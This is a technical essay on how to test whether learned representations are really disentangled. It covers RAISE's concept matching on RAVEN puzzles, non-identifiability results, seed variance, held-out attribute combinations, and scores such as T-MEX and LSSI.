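RAISE uses rule labels to choose the best matrix and again in training, where the value of L for that matrix is part of the objective, with a weight of 10. Suppose that early in training concept 4 gives colour's true rule an average probability of 0.27, while the other concepts give it 0.25. The matrix pairs colour with concept 4 because of this small difference, and training then adjusts the model until concept 4 follows colour's rule more closely. Because the pairing helped create the match, a good fit at the end mainly shows that training worked.

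As Shi and colleagues point out, the labels give only the type of rule for each attribute and don't describe the attributes themselves. But the labels do keep the attributes separate. If the third entry always concerns colour, the model can learn from the labels that something in the pictures changes according to the third entry and independently of the first two. A model without labels has to learn this from the pictures alone.

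The labels also don't record an attribute's value. A row of three small triangles and a row of three large ones are both labeled "constant" for size. A concept could therefore encode the sizes in a scrambled order and still get a perfect match, as long as the rule networks learned that order.

A concept that carries both size and colour could still match size perfectly, because each concept is a block of eight numbers. The block can hold size in some numbers and colour in others, and the network that chooses the rule can ignore the colour. If the concept were a single number, its rule would often be wrong for size. In a puzzle where size is constant and colour progresses, for example, the mixed number would progress too. RAISE encourages concepts to separate the two attributes, because it has to predict the whole block using one atomic rule, which makes a mixed block harder to learn. It doesn't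 guarantee separation, because each atomic rule is a three-layer network whose input covers the full grid, so it could in principle continue size and colour in different ways.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review a closely related problem called a reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives correct answers using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. In their example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model whose "red light" concept responds to both will always stop when it should. But if the rule changes so that in an emergency the car may go when there are no pedestrians, a model that has mistaken the pedestrians for a red light will drive on. Marconato and colleagues concentrate on models whose rules people write in advance, whereas RAISE learns its atomic rules. This gives RAISE more freedom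 to assign unintended meanings, so their warning that accuracy on the training task can't expose a shortcut should apply here too.

The matrix must also assign one concept each to type, size and colour, however poor the fit, and the best of eight concepts can fit fairly well by chance. If 5% of a batch of 512 puzzles are labelled, that gives about 26 labelled puzzles. If the four rules were equally common, a null encoder's concept would select colour's rule in 25% of those puzzles on average, but the best of eight would do so in about 37%.

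Testing the labels on new puzzles can still show that a concept predicts an attribute, which is the first and easiest of the four claims a match can support. The encoder processes each picture separately, so it can't store a puzzle's rule in the code. If concept 7 reliably predicts colour's rule in puzzles from outside the training set, and the rules for colour don't depend on the rules for size or type, then concept 7 must contain information about colour. The test doesn't show whether concept 7 contains anything else.

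### Concepts that the matrix leaves out

In Center, three concepts have ones in their columns of M, and the other five columns are empty. An empty column may belong to a redundant concept or to one that encodes rotation. Rotation has no rule label and either stays constant within each row or varies at random. Shi and colleagues confirm that some of the unassigned concepts encode rotation. They identified these from the interpolated pictures, since redundant concepts also have empty columns in M.

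Rotation also affects how many redundant concepts to expect. In the layout with two objects side by side, each object has a type, size, colour and rotation, which makes eight attributes for eight concepts. A fully disentangled code, with one concept per attribute, would therefore have no redundant concepts. The matrix would still have two empty columns, because only six of the attributes have rules that vary.

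The number of redundant concepts is partly a design choice. Shi and colleagues recommend starting with many concepts and reducing the number until the redundancy is reasonable. They report that extra concepts hardly affect accuracy, but that accuracy drops significantly when there are too few concepts to encode all the attributes. The number of empty columns is therefore not evidence that RAISE learned how many attributes the pictures have.

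### How much depends on the labels

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that only 5% of the training puzzles in the layouts without grids have rule labels. RAVEN's standard split puts 6,000 puzzles per layout in the training set, so about 300 have labels. The model can't learn what a large black pentagon looks like from these, and most of what the encoder and decoder learn must come from the other 5,700 puzzles.

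Even so, a few labels can decide how the model divides that information among its concepts. Shi and colleagues also trained RAISE without any rule labels, and the effect on accuracy differs enormously between layouts:

| Layout | Puzzles with labels | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center (one object) | 5% | 99.2% | 30.2% |
| L-R (two objects side by side) | 5% | 98.5% | 47.9% |
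| U-D (one object above another) | 5% | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| O-IC (one object inside another) | 5% | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| O-IG (a grid inside an object) | 20% | 89.3% | 56.9% |
| 2×2 grid | 100% | 68.2% | 30.4% |
| 3×3 grid | 100% | 77.7% | 32.0% |

The labels barely matter in O-IC, but removing them lowers accuracy by 69 percentage points in Center, which people find easiest. The strangest result is the gap between L-R and U-D. Accuracy without labels is 47.9% in L-R and 87.0% in U-D, even though the two layouts are almost the same task turned on its side. The gap is probably not due to difficulty, but to training without labels finding a useful set of concepts and rules only some of the time. The labels make that outcome much more reliable. Shi and colleagues say that the labels improve the concepts and stabilise learning.

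The 30.2% score for Center also makes the unlabelled model look worse than it is. On I-RAVEN, where the wrong answers are less similar to the right one, it scores 56.6%. Many of its predictions must be roughly correct but not precise enough to exclude a candidate that differs in one attribute.

Accuracy is only a rough guide to the concepts a model has learned. The Transformer reached 98.4% on ordinary Center puzzles with 256 numbers per picture, no rule labels and no separate concepts, so RAISE's 99.2% is not by itself evidence of separation. RAISE's 96.9% in O-IC suggests separation more strongly, since the Transformer scored only 14.5% there, but a model might also do well by dividing the pictures into concepts that don't correspond to type, size and colour.

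The accuracy figures also depend very little on the decoder, because they come from comparing codes. When Shi and colleagues instead compared the decoded picture with the candidates pixel by pixel, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 72.9%, and accuracy on the 3×3 grid fell from 77.7% to 38.1%. They attribute this to puzzles with several valid answers. If the rules require two triangles but leave their positions open, RAISE may have the right concepts but fail the pixel comparison because it drew the triangles in different places from those in the correct candidate. That explanation is plausible, but it means the 90.0% figure can't support a claim about what the decoder does with each concept.

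Attributes outside the rules also interfere with training. In the ordinary 2×2 grid, the objects within a picture may differ in ways that don't affect the answer, and RAISE reaches 68.2% even with labels for every puzzle. After Shi and colleagues removed this variation, RAISE reached 87.6% with labels for only 20% of the puzzles. So the weak results on grids don't necessarily mean that RAISE is bad at separating the attributes that have rules.

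### Measurements that would settle the claim

RAVEN's files describe the attributes of every picture, so a direct test would need no new labels. For Center, a tester could encode one picture from each of the 2,000 test puzzles and measure how strongly each of the eight concepts depends on type, size, colour and rotation. The fall in variance, which the same group used for CLAP and CRAB, would be a suitable measure if the tester used CLAP's formula. The results would show whether concept 7 encodes only colour, and which of the five unmatched concepts are redundant and which encode rotation.

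The tester could then solve the assignment problem using these strengths instead of the rule labels. If the result agreed with M, and each pair had a large margin over the best alternative, the match would no longer depend on the labels that trained the model. A null encoder with eight blocks of eight numbers would show how much of the strength is due to chance.

The version of RAISE trained without labels on O-IC offers an even cleaner test, because no rule label has influenced its concepts and its accuracy is less than one percentage point below the labelled version's. If its concepts match the recorded attributes one to one, RAISE learned the attributes in that layout without labels. Otherwise, the labels are responsible for the match in the published matrix, despite their small effect on accuracy.

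To check the decoder, the tester could take several thousand pairs of test pictures, replace the colour block of one picture in each pair with that of the other, decode the result, and measure its type, size, colour and rotation. The colour should change to that of the second picture, and the other three attributes should stay the same. The average change in size, for example, would measure one side effect of the swap.

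Finally, the odd-one-out test could cover every test puzzle instead of a few examples. The tester would alter type, size, colour and rotation separately and record the average rise in error for each of the eight concepts, relative to unaltered puzzles. If the code were clean, altering one attribute would raise the error in only one concept. Changes in rotation would be informative only in puzzles where rotation stays constant along the rows, because RAISE cannot predict random rotations.

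## Whether the match holds for retrained models and new attribute combinations

Training the same model twice on the same pictures can produce different codes, because training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. A concept that carries only size with one seed may carry a blend of size and brightness with another, so a match found in one trained copy could be luck. The match could also fail on pictures with combinations of attributes that were not in the training set.

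### Two models that draw the same pictures

Take the two-attribute example, with size s and brightness b normally distributed. Rotating the clean code by 45 degrees, and flipping one sign, gives

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

This is the sum-and-difference encoder from the comparison of scores. Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, they are independent, so they fit the reference distribution of a variational autoencoder exactly as well as s and b do. The decoder only needs one extra step, which is to compute s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2 before drawing the square.

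The two models produce every picture with the same probability, so no number of training images can determine which one is right. Yet u and v each have a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with both attributes. By contrast, the two numbers from the mixed encoder in earlier sections have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, so requiring independent numbers counts against that encoder.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Take two or more independent attributes z₁, …, z_d, each with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while

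∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

Every new number therefore depends on every attribute. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

1. Replace each attribute value by its percentile, which makes every attribute uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile.
3. Multiply by a matrix that preserves lengths and has no zero entries, such as the one that gives u and v. Independent standard normal numbers stay independent and standard normal.
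4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Suppose size and brightness start out uniformly distributed. A square with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 becomes (1.28, 0) in step 2, (0.91, 0.91) in step 3 and (0.82, 0.82) at the end. Lowering only its brightness to 0.1 changes both final numbers, giving (0.50, 0.97). Other matrices mix size and brightness in different proportions. One in the family that Locatello and colleagues use has entries with absolute values of 0.8 and 0.6, and a continuous range of others would also work.

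### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows that, even with unlimited data, something besides the images has to favour the clean solution. It doesn't show that trained models are mixed. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that some models may naturally settle on the clean solution, because the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data and training methods.

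The noise in a variational autoencoder can make training favor the clean code over the rotated one. The encoder adds noise to each latent number independently. Suppose the clean code needs a noise level of 0.1 for size and 0.4 for brightness. In the rotated code, the matching noise in u and v would have a correlation of −0.88, which the encoder can't produce. If these noise distributions are exactly normal, the best independent substitute lowers the training objective by about 0.75 per image. With equal noise levels, the difference is zero. That may be why a shape's horizontal and vertical position are easy to mix, as in the dSprites model whose sliders moved the shape diagonally.

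The theorem also allows arbitrarily complicated decoders. If pictures were weighted sums of the attributes, and the attributes were not normally distributed, linear independent component analysis could recover them. With two uniform attributes, for example, rotation alone makes u and v dependent, because when u is at its maximum, size and brightness must both be at theirs, so v must be zero. The four-step construction avoids this dependence by transforming the code nonlinearly, which a linear decoder couldn't undo.

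The theorem concerns learning from images alone. A tester who has the recorded attributes can distinguish the clean code from the rotated one with a single association matrix, but the result applies only to the copy of the model tested.

### Information that can settle the choice

A model is identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Several kinds of extra information can restore identifiability, and we can use the rotated code to see how each one works.

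- **Labels.** If the tester knows that size is some weighted sum of u and v, two images of known size are enough to find the weights. A curved or noisy relation needs more.
- **Time.** Suppose the squares come from a video in which size has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next and brightness only 0.1. In the clean code, size in one frame is unrelated to brightness in the next. In the rotated code, the correlation between u in one frame and v in the next is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, so requiring it to be zero rules out the rotation. If both attributes change equally fast, it is zero for both codes and doesn't help.
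- **Known interventions.** If a pair of pictures differs only in size, by one unit, the clean code changes in one number. The rotated code changes by 0.71 in both.
- **Sparse mechanisms.** The model may not need to know which attribute changed, only that few attributes change at a time. The absolute changes in the pair above add up to 1 in the clean code and 1.41 in the rotated one, so a penalty on this sum favours the clean code.

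Each of these replaces an unprovable claim about the code with an assumption about the data that people can often check. A researcher who says that a model learned its concepts without supervision should therefore state which assumption the claim depends on.

### How much depends on the seed

Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with a different extra penalty meant to separate the attributes. They trained each kind with six penalty strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had ten latent numbers and the same network design. The longer version of the study, published in 2020, added an eighth dataset and brought the total to more than 14,000 models.

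The type of model explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores on average. Type and penalty strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the seed. A lucky run with a bad penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one. The share left to the seed varied widely with the dataset and the score:

| Dataset | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
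| dSprites | 23% | 46% | 28% | 44% |
| 3D Shapes | 22% | 47% | 41% | 65% |
| Cars3D (images of cars) | 31% | 58% | 41% | 83% |
| SmallNORB (photographs of toys) | 11% | 19% | 12% | 18% |

These shares also depend on the range of settings tested. Including some very poor penalty strengths would make the settings look more important and the seed less so. The leftover variance includes any randomness in computing the score.

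Seeds matter most when a paper reports only its best run. Suppose the scores of retrained copies are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of five copies will score about 0.62 on average, and the best of 50 about 0.72, even though the method is the same.

The study also found that the training penalties made the noisy sampled codes nearly uncorrelated, but the means that testers use were often correlated. With two of the methods, β-VAE and β-TCVAE, stronger penalties made the means much more correlated. One plausible reason is that a nearly unused latent number can have a tiny mean that closely follows another number. Noise hides this relation in the sampled codes, but not in the means.

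### Picking a good copy without labels

Locatello and colleagues tested whether good retrained models can be identified without using the attributes. They tried the reconstruction error, the penalty on the code, the overall training objective and the dependence between latent numbers, but none of these consistently predicted the disentanglement scores.

They also tried settings that had worked elsewhere. They took the type of model and penalty strength that did best for one score, dataset and seed, and compared a model using those settings and a new seed with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the model with the selected settings did at least as well as the randomly chosen one.

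| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Random choice would give about 50%. Good settings therefore help, but reaching 81.9% requires labels for the dataset on which the model will be used. Most of the advantage disappears on a new dataset, and good settings still don't show which seeds happened to work well.

Even with labels, the choice of model depends on the score used. Most scores were positively correlated across models, strongly on dSprites and two of its variants but only mildly on the other datasets. Two models separated the attributes about equally well, judging by their interpolated images, but the first had a higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) and a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94).

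These results date from 2019 and 2020 and cover models that learned from images alone, mostly computer-drawn, with a few independent attributes. They don't establish the failure rate of newer methods or of methods with extra information. Weak supervision, for instance, seems to make model selection easier. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), the reconstruction loss of models trained on pairs of related images predicted how well their codes worked in a later reasoning task, at least when that task had little training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), whose matching method came up earlier, still finds a dependence on the training run in networks that extract features from the inside of other models.

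### Combinations missing from training

A tester can retrain a model many times and find a clean match in every copy, but still only have tested familiar combinations. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, removed combinations from the training set and then asked models to redraw the missing pictures. They distinguished three levels of difficulty, which on dSprites looked like this:

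- **Recombination to element.** They divided each of the five attributes into three groups of values, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one: ellipses in one corner, within a limited range of sizes and rotations.
- **Recombination to range.** They removed every square from the right half of the picture. The model still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **Extrapolation.** They removed everything from the right half, so the model never saw those positions at all.

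The models were a plain variational autoencoder, β-VAEs with two penalty strengths and FactorVAEs with three. All of them passed the easiest test, and none passed the other two. How well a model separated the attributes affected the type of error it made but not which tests it passed. When asked for a square on the right, models whose codes mixed the attributes tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while models whose codes separated them better drew the most similar shape they had seen in that position.

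Imperfect separation can't fully explain the failure to draw missing combinations. Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder without an encoder, giving it the true attribute values as its code. It made smaller errors overall but still failed to draw those combinations. Decoders with separate inputs for each coordinate also failed in the blurred-spot experiments of Liang and colleagues, described earlier.

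Montero and colleagues then tried a task that requires recombination. The model receives two pictures and an instruction, such as "shape", and must redraw the first picture with the shape of the second. The error below is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better drawings.

| Removed from training | Disentanglement | Error on training pictures | Error on removed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
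| One combination (element) | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| All values beyond a cutoff | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The model in the middle row had the least clean code of the three, so its failure alone is weak evidence about clean codes.

### Separating encoder errors from decoder errors

A drawing can be wrong because the encoder gave the new picture the wrong code, or because the decoder drew the right code wrongly. In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues used the same redrawing task to separate these causes. The task changes one attribute at a time, so it also provides the kind of extra information that can make a model identifiable. It worked well for this, as the models they analysed typically had alignment scores above 0.95.

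The researchers matched one latent number to each attribute, then plotted the encoder's values for attribute combinations that were in the training set and for those left out. The values for training combinations were tightly grouped in the right places. For the left-out combinations in dSprites (squares in the right half of the image) and 3D Shapes (blue and purple pills), the values shifted towards those of training combinations, so the encoder had in effect encoded the wrong shape. The shift was smaller for MPI3D, the robot-arm dataset, but the values there were more scattered than usual.

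Two further experiments confirmed that the encoder was at fault. In one, Montero and colleagues removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true attribute values directly. In the other, they trained a complete model on all the pictures, froze its decoder and retrained only the encoder, without pictures of the held-out combinations. The encoder failed in both. Since a decoder given perfect inputs also failed in the 2021 experiment, either half of a model can fail by itself.

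The encoder's failure is more damaging to the match. An association matrix computed from ordinary test pictures could show a nearly perfect shape concept even though that concept is wrong for squares on the right, a combination missing from training. The match would then hold only for combinations in the training data.

Some new combinations are easier for models than others. When Montero and colleagues removed the 3D Shapes pictures that paired certain floor hues with certain wall hues, the models redrew the missing pictures correctly, and the encoder's values were in the right places. They attribute this to the floor and wall occupying separate pixels, which lets a model learn each colour on its own, whereas a square's shape and position determine the same pixels, so the model must learn how they combine. Using separate discrete numbers for shape didn't solve this problem, and neither did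 a model designed to learn how attributes transform the image.

The explanation fits most of the results, but one success is hard to reconcile with it. A model whose decoder receives the coordinates of each pixel could place a circle in the middle of the picture after training only on circles elsewhere, even though a circle's horizontal and vertical positions also determine the same pixels. The same kind of model failed when the training pictures contained both triangles and squares, and only squares were missing from the middle. So the design of the decoder probably matters as well as the interaction between attributes, and shape seems to be particularly hard.

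Later work has made progress but hasn't settled the question. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that a model that represents each object separately solved range tests that earlier models had failed, but still struggled with some tests involving shape. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that the negative results came from variational autoencoders that use single numbers as concepts, and asks whether blocks of numbers could do better. Two recent papers, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), still describe the relationship between disentanglement and new combinations as unresolved. A high disentanglement score therefore can't replace a test on held-out combinations. RAISE's held-out tests don't provide this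 evidence, because they withheld combinations of rules and attributes rather than combinations of attributes within a picture.

### Whether a clean code helps with reasoning

If a clean match is useful, models that have one should do better at tasks that rely on the attributes. Van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), using puzzles similar to RAVEN's that they made from modified dSprites and 3D Shapes pictures. In each puzzle, one to three attributes stay constant along every row, and the solver picks the missing picture from six candidates.

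They trained 360 encoders from four families of variational autoencoder on the individual pictures. For each encoder, they trained ten reasoning networks that received only the encoder's codes, 3,600 networks in all. They then compared the encoders' disentanglement scores with the networks' accuracy at different points in training.

Up to about 20,000 training steps, networks with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate. Accuracy was most strongly related to the FactorVAE score and the older β-VAE score, slightly less to DCI disentanglement, and fairly weakly to MIG and SAP. By 100,000 steps, none of the scores was still strongly related to accuracy, and the encoder's reconstruction error had become the better predictor. That makes sense if a network with enough training can learn to undo the mixing but can't recover information the code has lost.

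*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the experiment on 3D Shapes and also found a benefit only when data was limited. Limited data can still mean hundreds of thousands of puzzles, since each step in van Steenkiste and colleagues' study used 32 new ones, or 640,000 over 20,000 steps. By contrast, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable gain in a simpler task, where a classifier learned to predict the attributes from 100 or 10,000 labelled examples. A reasoning network has to compare attributes across several pictures, which may be why mixing them slows it down more than it slows a classifier.

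This is decent evidence that some kind of separation speeds up learning, but it doesn't show that a one-to-one match is necessary. The FactorVAE score, which was among the best predictors, is a perfect 1.0 for the mixed encoder. The training and test puzzles also came from the same distribution, so the benefit was in speed, not in handling new combinations.

### Standing in for the true variable

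Another way to test a match is to use the concept in place of the attribute in a calculation whose correct answer is known. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to causal questions, such as how much a treatment changes an outcome on average.

Suppose a treatment T and an outcome Y both depend on size:

T = s + e₁ and Y = T + s + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with variance 1. The true effect of T on Y is 1. A regression that ignores size gives 1.5, because large squares have both more treatment and a higher outcome. Adding the clean z1 to the regression gives the correct answer of 1. Adding the mixed z1 gives 1.17, since z1 leaves 20% of the variance in size unexplained. Adding both mixed concepts gives exactly 1 again, because together they determine size. The same mixed code can therefore be inadequate or perfect, depending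 on how the analysis uses it.

Yao and colleagues turn this into a score called T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity). The tester first writes down a table V of zeros and ones saying which attributes each concept should depend on. For each concept Ẑⱼ and attribute Zᵢ, a statistical test then checks whether

Ẑⱼ is independent of Zᵢ once all the other attributes are known.

The corresponding cell of a second table, Ŵ, is 1 if the test rejects independence and 0 otherwise. T-MEX is the number of cells in which V and Ŵ differ, so lower is better. With enough data, the clean two-attribute encoder should score close to 0 and the mixed encoder 2, because each mixed concept also depends on the wrong attribute.

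Correlated attributes don't change this because, as with Almudévar and Ortega's minimality, only the dependence that remains once the right attribute is known counts against a concept. This is the main advantage over R² and MCC. (Yao and colleagues go too far in saying that MCC would be 1 for concepts that are weighted sums of two attributes. The mixed encoder's 0.89 is a counterexample.)

Even a perfect code won't always score 0. If each test has a false alarm rate α and detects real dependence with probability β, the expected score for a correct code is at most

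α × (number of zeros in V) + (1 − β) × (number of ones in V).

With six attributes, ten concepts and six expected matches, V has 54 zeros. Testing each zero at α = 0.05 gives 2.7 false alarms on average, so Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when all the tests use the same data.

In a simulation, researchers trained a model to recover one hidden variable, Z₁, which influenced both a treatment and an outcome. They compared this model with an undertrained one and with a copy whose concept they deliberately mixed with two other variables, Z₂ and Z₃. Each result is an average over 50 datasets of 4,096 observations.

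| Model | T-MEX | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The well-trained model's 0.12 is about what false alarms alone would produce. Its concept predicts Z₂ and Z₃ well only because they are related to Z₁. By R², the mixed concept appears to measure Z₁ well and to contain less unwanted information than the well-trained one, but T-MEX gives it the worst possible result for the unwanted variables. Yao and colleagues also report that T-MEX closely follows the error in the estimated treatment effect, which is encouraging, though three models are few for establishing such a relation.

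Their second experiment used videos of ants to test whether a chemical treatment changed how often they groomed each other. Researchers had treated some of the ants, and 2,400 models classified the behaviour from the videos. Among models with more than 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 had smaller errors in the estimated effect than those with a T-MEX of 1 (p = 0.0047). The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not measure the size of the difference.

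For these models, a T-MEX of 1 most likely means that the classifier's errors depended on the treatment. Suppose ants in both groups groom 30% of the time, and the classifier detects 90% of grooming in untreated ants but 80% in treated ones. It would report 27% and 24%, which is a false effect. Equal detection rates prevent this, but the estimate can still be wrong. If the true rates are 30% and 40% and the classifier detects 85% of grooming in both groups, it reports a difference of 8.5 points instead of 10. T-MEX would still be 0, because it tests what a concept depends on, not whether its scale is right. It also treats slight and strong dependence on the wrong attribute the same, provided the test detects it.

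### A protocol for testing the match again

These experiments suggest three additions to the tests on a single model.

1. **Retrain with several seeds.** Fix the settings first, train at least five copies and preferably ten, and match concepts to attributes separately in each, since the order will differ. Report every copy's results, including the worst. If all five copies have a clean match, the true success rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%.

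2. **Hold out combinations of attributes.** Remove a whole range of combinations for at least one pair of attributes that affect separate parts of the picture, such as floor and wall hue, and one pair that affects the same part, such as shape and position. Determine the pairing on familiar pictures and keep it fixed. To test the encoder, encode the missing pictures and compare the concepts with the recorded attributes. To test the decoder, build the missing code from familiar pictures, for example by giving a square on the left the position concept of an ellipse on the right, then decode it and measure the result. The encoder never processes a missing picture in this test, so it can't cause the error by misreading one.

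3. **Use the concepts in a task that depends on the match.** This could be estimating an effect while adjusting for a single concept, or learning a rule about one attribute from few examples. As a control, scale the concepts to equal variance, rotate pairs of them by 45 degrees and repeat the task. The rotated code contains the same information, so any loss in performance comes from the mixing. If performance stays the same, the task doesn't depend on the match, and success at it is no evidence for one.

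## Checking models whose true attributes are unknown

Photographs come without a record of what is in them, and nobody has listed everything that a large pretrained model has learned. A tester can use another model to guess the attributes, or use a score that needs no labels. Either method can give a bad code a good score, so the tester also needs to try the method on cases with a known answer, such as computer-drawn pictures, random networks and artificial data with planted features.

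### Labels from a vision-language model

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* labels videos with GPT-4o, a vision-language model that can answer questions about images. GPT-4o first compares many pairs of videos and describes how they differ, and the software groups these answers into attributes. GPT-4o then proposes a short list of values for each attribute, such as black, brown and blonde for hair colour, and picks one for each video. The latent exploration stage described earlier uses these labels to find which latent numbers belong to each attribute. GPT-4o can also judge decoded videos by reporting which attributes changed after a swap.

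The resulting list of attributes can have gaps. Users can drop attributes that rarely differ between videos, such as those that differ in less than 10% of comparisons. If a share p of people wear glasses, two random people differ on this with probability 2p(1 − p), so a 10% cut-off removes any yes-or-no attribute that fewer than about 5% of people have. On VoxCelebOne, a collection of videos of people talking, the software found six attributes, and the researchers added five more by hand, including age and glasses.

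They then compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for 100 videos. Accuracy was 100% for sex, 99% for glasses, 84% for hair colour, 82% for earrings, 72% for lighting, 65% for age group and 63% for shirt colour. With so few videos, the 95% interval for earrings is about 73% to 88%. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

To find out how such errors affect the scores, the researchers evaluated six models on two datasets with known attributes, once with the true labels and once with the judge's. The datasets were Sprites, which contains short animations of cartoon characters, and a video version of 3D Shapes. The table shows modularity, which is 1 if each group of latent numbers carries only one attribute.

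| Model | Sprites, true labels | Sprites, judge | 3D Shapes, true labels | 3D Shapes, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSM-SKD | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| MGP-VAE | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sparse-AE | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| SKD | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| β-VAE | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Plain VAE | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The judge roughly halves the best model's score on both datasets. Its labels probably lower the score twice, first when the exploration stage matches latent numbers to attributes and again when the software computes the score.

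The ranking of the models is more reliable. The researchers averaged modularity with three other scores and described the agreement between the two rankings as almost perfect. On Sprites, the published averages give the same order. On 3D Shapes, SKD moves from fifth place to third, and the rank correlation is 0.83. The judge's labels are therefore good enough to distinguish a much better model from a worse one, but a nearly clean code could still get a modularity of only 0.43 with them.

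### How a judge's errors enter the match

Random errors in the judge's labels weaken every measured association. Suppose half of the people in a dataset wear earrings and the judge is wrong 18% of the time, equally often in both directions. Its labels then have a correlation of 1 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.64 with the truth, so even a perfect earrings concept has a correlation of only 0.64 with the labels. If the tester knows the error rate, they can correct for this by dividing the measured correlation by 0.64.

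Errors that depend on another attribute are more dangerous because they can reverse the result. Suppose a judge of the squares in the two-attribute example tends to see bright squares as larger and large squares as brighter, and reports

size = (2s + b)/√5 and brightness = (s + 2b)/√5.

These are the mixed encoder's formulas, so by this judge's labels it has a perfect MCC of 1.0, while the clean encoder has 0.89. DCI disentanglement with linear weights is 1.0 for the mixed encoder and 0.08 for the clean one. Real judges could make this kind of error, since hair looks darker in dim light. A judge and a model trained on similar photographs might even share the confusion.

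The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal such errors. A tester should label a sample by hand and compute the judge's accuracy separately for each value of the other attributes, for example its accuracy on hair colour in bright and in dim light. The 100 videos used for VoxCelebOne are too few for this.

Even perfect labels can't remove correlations in the photographs, such as the one between sex and facial hair. The tester can compare men with and without beards, but can't create the missing combinations, which is possible with computer-drawn pictures.

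### A score without labels

Lang and colleagues, whose automated interpolation came up earlier, also propose a score that needs no attributes. It is part of a framework called bfVAE, which combines several variational autoencoders into one training objective to minimise:

reconstruction error + β|KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C| + γ KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)).

The β term pushes the amount of information in the code towards a target C, and the γ term penalises dependence between the latent numbers. Setting γ = C = 0 gives the β-VAE, and setting β = 1 and C = 0 gives FactorVAE.

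The score, called the latent space separation index (LSSI), starts from a table A of how strongly each concept k affects each input feature i. For images the features are pixels, and for a spreadsheet they are its columns. The index compares every pair of concepts:

LSSI = c₁c₂ × Σ |A(k, i) − A(j, i)| / Σ [A(k, i) + A(j, i)],

where both sums run over all pairs of concepts k and j and all features i, and the entries of A are absolute values. The factor c₁ lowers the score if the concepts leave many features unexplained, and c₂ lowers it if one or two concepts do all the work. If no two concepts affect the same feature, the ratio is 1.

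In the two-attribute example, with size and brightness as the features, the clean code scores 1. In the mixed code, changing z1 produces four times as much variance in size as in brightness, and changing z2 does the reverse, so the score is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The sum-and-difference code, in which each concept affects both features equally, scores 0.

These scores depend on the choice of features. If the spreadsheet had columns for s + b and s − b instead of size and brightness, the clean code would score 0 and the sum-and-difference code would score 1. LSSI therefore measures whether concepts affect separate features. This is the same as matching separate attributes only if the attributes themselves affect separate features. Floor hue and wall hue in 3D Shapes nearly do, but an object's horizontal and vertical position change many of the same pixels, so a perfect code for position would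 score badly.

Lang and colleagues used only artificial spreadsheets to compare LSSI with scores based on known attributes. The smaller spreadsheet had 1,000 rows, with 15 columns generated from four hidden factors. They trained each model ten times, matched the concepts across runs and averaged the tables before computing LSSI. One version of the table comes from interpolation with the decoder, and the other from a regression that predicts each concept from the columns.

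| Model | LSSI, interpolation | LSSI, regression | β-VAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
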